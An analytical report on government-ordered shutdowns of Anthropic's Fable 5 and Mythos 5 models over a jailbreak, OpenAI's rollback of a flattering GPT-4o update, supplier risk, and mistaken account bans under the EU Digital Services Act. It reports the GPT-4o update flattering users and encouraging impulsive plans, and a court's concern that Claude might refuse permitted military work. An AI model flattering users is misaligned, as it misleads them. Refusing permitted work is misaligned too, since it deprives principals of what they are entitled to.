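The order was based on fear of misuse, since nobody had publicly identified an attack that used the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials worried about China getting the model, and notes that China could try to copy it through distillation. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* says Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion.

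### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. Both sides may be describing the same conversations, because Anthropic argued on Friday that the jailbreak was minor and did not show a flaw in Fable's safety systems.

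A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not conducted a review, because this type of letter does not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests.

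Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also warned that no provider can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak. If any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

Many security experts also opposed the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories said Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The order therefore took a useful tool from defenders but left attackers with their alternatives. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's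 AI model* (2026) adds that the signatories wanted future restrictions to go no further than necessary and to give companies time to fix problems first.

The letter is persuasive about the harm to defenders, many of whom had signed it, but it is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's description of its product. The company had kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, and still says the model finds and exploits flaws better than any other. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, made this point in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand."

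### How the models came back

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the power to change the list or reimpose licensing, according to The State of AI, a news site. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

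The less restricted model came back first. This order makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the models, because it could review a list of a hundred organisations but not Fable's whole user base.

Besides adding the new classifier, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

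This is the kind of agreed trigger that O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to have before an incident, but it might not have settled the June dispute. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. But if the technique mostly involved asking the model to fix code, it might score high on ease of discovery. The companies would still have to decide how to combine the scores.

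Anthropic says it will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak. Its example is a jailbreak that people are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A government trying to prevent the first such attack will probably want a provider to act sooner.

### The return to an earlier GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew a model update much more easily in April 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's account, published on 2 May, the company had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, then began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

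OpenAI thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its tests and a user trial looked good.

The fault lay in how the model behaved with ordinary users, so OpenAI had no attackers to identify and no reason to treat some customers differently. It also had a previous version that did the same job, so users could carry on working. Anthropic, by contrast, could offer Fable users only Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A rollback works well when an update has added a fault, but is much less satisfactory when the danger comes from the abilities that customers are paying for.

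### What a shutdown costs customers

Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. A 99.9% availability guarantee allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, so the shutdown equaled nearly 50 years of that allowance.

The damage would have been worse if customers had had more time to build on the model. Fable had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, but companies and public bodies still had to stop projects they had just begun. Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, said researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it. Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened the cyber defences of American allies.

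When the US defence department considered removing Claude, ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reported that replacing it would probably take at least three months. Staff would have to change the data they fed into the models and check that the replacements behaved as expected.

A customer can shorten the interruption by keeping a second supplier ready. As an invented example, suppose that switching takes 60 days without preparation and two days with it. In an 18-day shutdown, an unprepared customer would do better to wait and lose 18 days of work, while a prepared one would lose two. If such a shutdown has a 2% chance of happening in any year, preparation saves an average of 0.32 days of work a year, which is worth $16,000 to a business that loses $50,000 for each day without the model. If the model never came back, preparation would save 58 days instead of 16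 and be worth $58,000 a year. A small firm might therefore sensibly risk having no second supplier, but a hospital should not.

A second supplier helps less if the same government can restrict both, as the US government did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Suppose that each year a supplier has a 1% chance of shutting down for its own reasons and a 1% chance of being shut down by government order. A customer with one supplier then has about a 2% chance of losing service. Adding a second supplier reduces this only to about 1% if the same order would shut down both. If the second supplier has the same risks but is under a different government, and the two governments act independently, the chance of losing both is about 0.04%.

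Customers who run an open-weight model on their own machines are fully protected from remote shutdown, though the model may be less capable. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, limiting the use of AI may be safer than relying on a fallback.

Lawyers gave companies similar advice after the shutdown. Brian Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie told Bracy that companies should plan for AI models becoming unavailable. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June, but all users would have had to hand over more personal information, and foreign users would still have lost access.

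### The power to switch a model off

The order strengthened calls in Europe for AI systems that no foreign government could disable. Bracy quotes Bruno Retaillau, a French presidential candidate, as saying that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

A government with this power may not need to use it often. In June Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Providers that saw a competitor lose its best product for 18 days may feel obliged to take part in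 the review.

The provider has similar power over its customers, and the US defence department had complained about Anthropic's power months earlier. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. In February 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from defence work.

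In a court filing, the Defense Department argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed its red lines (Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*). The military was reportedly using Claude in the war with Iran to help process intelligence and targeting data. It gave itself six months to phase the model out to avoid disrupting critical operations, according to Fortune (2026).

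Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. Ramasamy, a company representative, told the court that its staff could not log into a military system to alter or disable Claude during an operation, and that updates would need the government's approval (AI News (2026), relaying a *Wired* report). In April Anthropic added that it could not see into or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them in classified settings, and that the Pentagon could test them beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

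If that description is right, Anthropic can't monitor how the military uses these copies of Claude or cut off its access for breaking the rules, as it could with a hosted model. The military wouldn't have to worry about a sudden shutdown, and Anthropic would have to rely on the contract and on how it had trained the model.

The judges pressed this last point in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch. He said the military would need new versions of Claude within months and could not see how they worked. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government's lawyer feared hidden restrictions in the software. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a department that didn't trust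 the model could simply stop buying it. Another judge, Karen Henderson, called the supply-risk designation "a spectacular overreach".

Courts have since ruled differently on the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

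## Mistaken bans and appeals

Someone whose account is banned by mistake may find out from a failed login, and then has to persuade the provider that it made a mistake. By contrast, customers knew what had happened when the US government's order took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic's published counts of bans, appeals and reversals are the best public evidence on how often mistaken bans happen, but they are easy to misread.

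### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

The table starts with figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) for the second half of 2024 and continues with Anthropic's updates for each half-year since. The percentages are approximate because they come from rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
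| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from the previous reporting period to the first half of 2026, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Reversals grew faster because the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Users filed about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in both periods. At the earlier success rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans in the first half of 2026 instead of 42,000.

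Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Its bans may have become less accurate as their number grew, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have reversed one large batch of mistaken bans. In describing the figures, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy until August 2025, but since January 2026 it has also listed breaches of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy. If it now counts more kinds of ban, the later totals aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones.

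### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The 0.37% would be the share of bans that were mistaken only if every wrongly banned user appealed and the reviewers always decided correctly. If a share *a* of wrongly banned users appeal, and a share *s* of those appeals succeed, the number of wrongful bans is:

correct reversals / (*a* × *s*)

If all 42,000 reversals were correct and 80% of justified appeals succeeded, the number of wrongful bans would still depend heavily on what share of wrongly banned users appealed.

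| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 52,500 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 525,000 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 1.05 million | 9.2% |

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which row is closest to the truth. A business that depends on Claude will almost certainly appeal, but someone who used a free account twice may try another chatbot instead.

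The total number of bans is also a poor base for the calculation, because many banned accounts are automated or disposable. If 11 million of the 11.4 million were accounts opened in bulk for spam or resale, and nobody appealed those bans, the 42,000 reversals would be more than 10% of the remaining 400,000 bans. A ban on an ordinary customer would then be far more likely to be mistaken than the overall figure suggests.

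The share of appeals that succeed has a different weakness, which is that misusers can appeal too and lose nothing by trying. If a provider made its appeal form easier to find and more misusers used it, the success rate would fall even though the bans were no more accurate. Reviewers also reverse some correct bans because they believe a misuser's story.

The totals also combine very different decisions. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service, which require users to be adults. If Anthropic mistakes one customer for a minor and another for a hacker, both count toward the same total, even though different checks failed.

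### What a random audit would add

A provider could directly estimate how often its bans are mistaken by picking banned accounts at random and giving them to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions. The sample would include people who never appealed.

If the reviewers examined 1,000 bans and found 20 mistaken, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Across 11.4 million bans, that range would mean about 150,000 to 350,000 mistaken ones. At 15 minutes a case, the audit would take 250 hours, which is very little for a company that received 398,000 appeals in six months.

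A single sample of banned accounts would probably consist mostly of bulk accounts, so the provider would need separate samples for paying customers and for each reason for a ban. It should also re-examine some of the appeals it rejected. Reviewers would disagree about borderline cases, and having two people judge each case would show how often they disagree. If a customer had zero data retention, there might be no conversation left to review.

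### What other providers publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the first half of 2026 on government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI also reports on its moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that this data covers only the EU, and that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions. The number of suspensions therefore doesn't show how many people lost access.

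The Act calls for providers to report indicators of how often their automated tools make mistakes. In its report for 2024, OpenAI gave no error rate for account closures. It said manual review typically identified the violations behind them, and cited a 42% improvement on an internal test for the model it uses to moderate content.

No comparable totals seem to exist for Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok or Mistral's Le Chat. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers its very large platforms and its search engine. Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists contact points and instructions for reporting illegal content. Anthropic is easier to criticise here than its competitors partly because it publishes more.

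Social networks and online shops publish much more, but their figures are a poor basis for comparison. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses official data for the second half of 2025 and reports reversal rates from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Most of those appeals probably concerned single posts or products rather than whole accounts. Anthropic's 10.6% looks low compared with most of these rates, but that doesn't mean Anthropic makes fewer mistakes.

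### How mistaken bans happen

A provider can misjudge what a user was doing. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after they used its service for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account, apologised and said it had never forbidden reverse engineering. A quick review by someone who knew the policy should therefore have been enough to clear the researcher.

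An account can also be banned because of its links to other banned accounts. *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, attributes OpenAI's wave of bans in November 2026 to software that picked out accounts in batches. Some users said the software had wrongly linked them to banned accounts. If they were right, sharing a payment card or a computer with a banned user may have been enough to get an account banned.

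Most of the users quoted in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) said they had received no email before losing access on 7 November, though their reports were unverified when they appeared. One said they had held their account for five years, and a developer reported losing access to years of chats and saved memories. People who use ChatGPT for work can also lose half-finished projects and material they owe to clients.

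VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), an article on a VPN review site, adds that one of the banned users belonged to an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity specialists, and that several people had their appeals rejected within minutes. OpenAI said in its 2024 report that a person reviews such appeals. A few minutes is enough time for a person to reject a clear case, but hardly enough to investigate a disputed one.

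*ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网, reports that OpenAI's support staff replied on the company's forum that they could not discuss individual accounts there. They told users to appeal through the link in the ban email, or through a form if no email had arrived. They didn't explain the bans in the reply, and OpenAI had not published the total number of bans, so outsiders couldn't tell a large mistake from a justified clean-up in which a few innocent people lost their accounts.

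A mistaken ban on a company can cut off all its staff at once. Tom's Hardware reported that Belo, an Argentine start-up, lost access to Claude on more than 60 accounts after what it called a vague notice of a policy violation. Belo could appeal only through a Google form. Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours.

One company said that during such a lockout its administrators lost access to the usage and billing pages, but its API keys kept working and it still received a renewal bill. Anthropic has not confirmed this. If the account is right, the administrators could not see what the company was spending or check whether someone was using a stolen key, which is a common innocent explanation for suspicious activity.

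Publicity seems to help banned users regain access, though few have an audience like that of Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic suspended him for "suspicious" activity and reinstated him within hours after the case attracted attention.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, gives users some protection against mistaken bans, but how much depends on the type of service. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, "hosting services" are those that store information for their users, such as web hosts and social networks. (The term does not refer to hosted models.) If a hosting service closes an account because of something the user provided, it must give clear and specific reasons by the time the ban takes effect. These must include the facts it relied on, the law or rule in question, any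 use of automated tools in the decision, and how the user can challenge the ban.

Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' material to the public, have further duties. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform must reverse its mistakes "without undue delay". A user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. The platform doesn't have to follow the body's decision. Small companies are generally exempt from these further duties.

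The Act leaves several gaps for banned AI users. Its duty to give reasons applies when a provider objects to information the user supplied, so a ban for logging in from the wrong country or sharing a payment card may fall outside it. The Act sets no fixed deadline for a platform's own review. It requires a warning only before a platform suspends people who frequently provide "manifestly illegal" content.

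Companies don't always explain their decisions well, even when they have a duty to give reasons. Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the Act in 2025, and heise online's *DSA Report* lists poor explanations for account suspensions among the main grievances.

### Which AI services the Act covers

Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so the chat doesn't fit the definition of an online platform. Features that let people publish things are more likely to fit. In its cover letter, OpenAI lists ChatGPT, its search function, the public catalogue of customised GPTs, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. OpenAI also says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the Act's complaint process. The API isn't on the list, so a company that loses API access probably has to rely on its contract.

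Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that "some aspects" of Claude.ai are within the Act's scope. The overview doesn't specify which aspects, so a banned user can't tell from it whether they have a right to complain.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Services in this class have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and face stricter duties. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation applies to the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately is still open.

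From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The designation does not itself give banned users a right of appeal, because the complaint and dispute rules apply to online platforms, not search engines. But the risks OpenAI has to assess include harm to fundamental rights, so an auditor or researcher could reasonably ask how often it closes accounts by mistake. Anthropic won't face the same questions soon, because it calculated that its number of EU users was well below the threshold for designation in the six months to October 2025.

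### Outside review in practice

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how hard it is for an outsider to review a ban. The centre is one of the certified dispute bodies and covers six social media services, but no AI provider. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, over 5,000 of them within its remit. It could examine the evidence and reach a decision in fewer than 150 cases, and sided with the user in 35% of those.

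In most of the other cases, the platform didn't send the content that had led to the suspension. The centre then decides in the user's favour by default, but the platform can still keep the account closed, and many users write to the centre in frustration. Across all types of dispute, a decision took 65 days on average.

In Maynard's data, outside bodies ruled against the very large platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided in the second half of 2025. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of decisions over the year to March 2026 were default decisions, so the 85.5% probably reflects missing evidence at least as much as bad decisions by the platforms.

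An outside body that reviewed bans on AI accounts would face a more severe version of the same problem. The evidence against a chatbot user is a private conversation, a pattern across accounts or a tip from another company, rather than a public post as is usual on social media. The provider would have to show the reviewer material it would prefer to keep secret, and the user would have to agree to let a stranger read their chats.

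### Remedies and the case for secrecy

The easiest remedy is to let banned users keep their work. Anthropic allows people on its individual plans to log in and export their data after a ban for violating the Usage Policy. This gives misusers little that's new, since they have already seen the answers, and a provider could withhold the few conversations that contain something dangerous. The people who reported losing years of chats in November would have been much better off with an export option, even if their bans had stood.

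A user who isn't told about a ban may mistake it for a technical fault and not know there is a decision to appeal. Notifying users has little downside, because the closed account would alert a misuser even without a notice.

Deciding whether to give specific reasons for a ban is harder, because misusers also learn what to change. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, 500 of them by mistake. If giving specific reasons raises the share of wronged users who get their accounts back from 20% to 60%, it helps 200 more of them. If it also helps 3% of the 9,500 misusers avoid the next ban, 285 misusers benefit. With these invented numbers, the provider should give the reasons if the misuse is spam, and probably keep them vague if it is malware.

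Users can contest a mistaken ban more easily when the provider gives specific reasons. A provider can tell a user that it closed the account for sharing a login, for prompts about malware in a certain week, or for a link to another account, without disclosing its thresholds or which detail revealed the link. That is enough for a researcher to explain their work or for a family to explain a shared card. The Act allows this level of detail because it requires reasons to be as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances".

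Secrecy also has limited effect on misusers, because someone with hundreds of accounts can learn from which ones survive. An honest user with only one account can't make that comparison and has no way to work out what went wrong. The case for secrecy is strongest for the few skilled groups that providers investigate individually, and weakest for bans that software imposes by the thousand.

Anthropic says it will answer appeals "as soon as we can". A fixed deadline would be expensive but possible. The 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 came to about 2,200 a day. At 15 minutes each, they would require roughly 80 reviewers working seven hours a day, every day of the week. A provider could answer companies and long-standing customers first, because they lose most by waiting. It would also need protection against people who flood it with appeals. The Act lets platforms suspend the processing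 of complaints from people who often file baseless ones, and Maynard counts about 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in six months.

Reviewers make more mistakes when they hurry, so a tight deadline works best if the account isn't fully closed during the review. When the only evidence is a shared card or an unusual location, the provider can lower the account's quota or switch off its riskier features until someone reviews the case. Such partial limits would be reckless for a person who seems to be planning an attack. If a provider suspends a whole company, it should leave one administrator able to see the bills, replace the keys and file the appeal.
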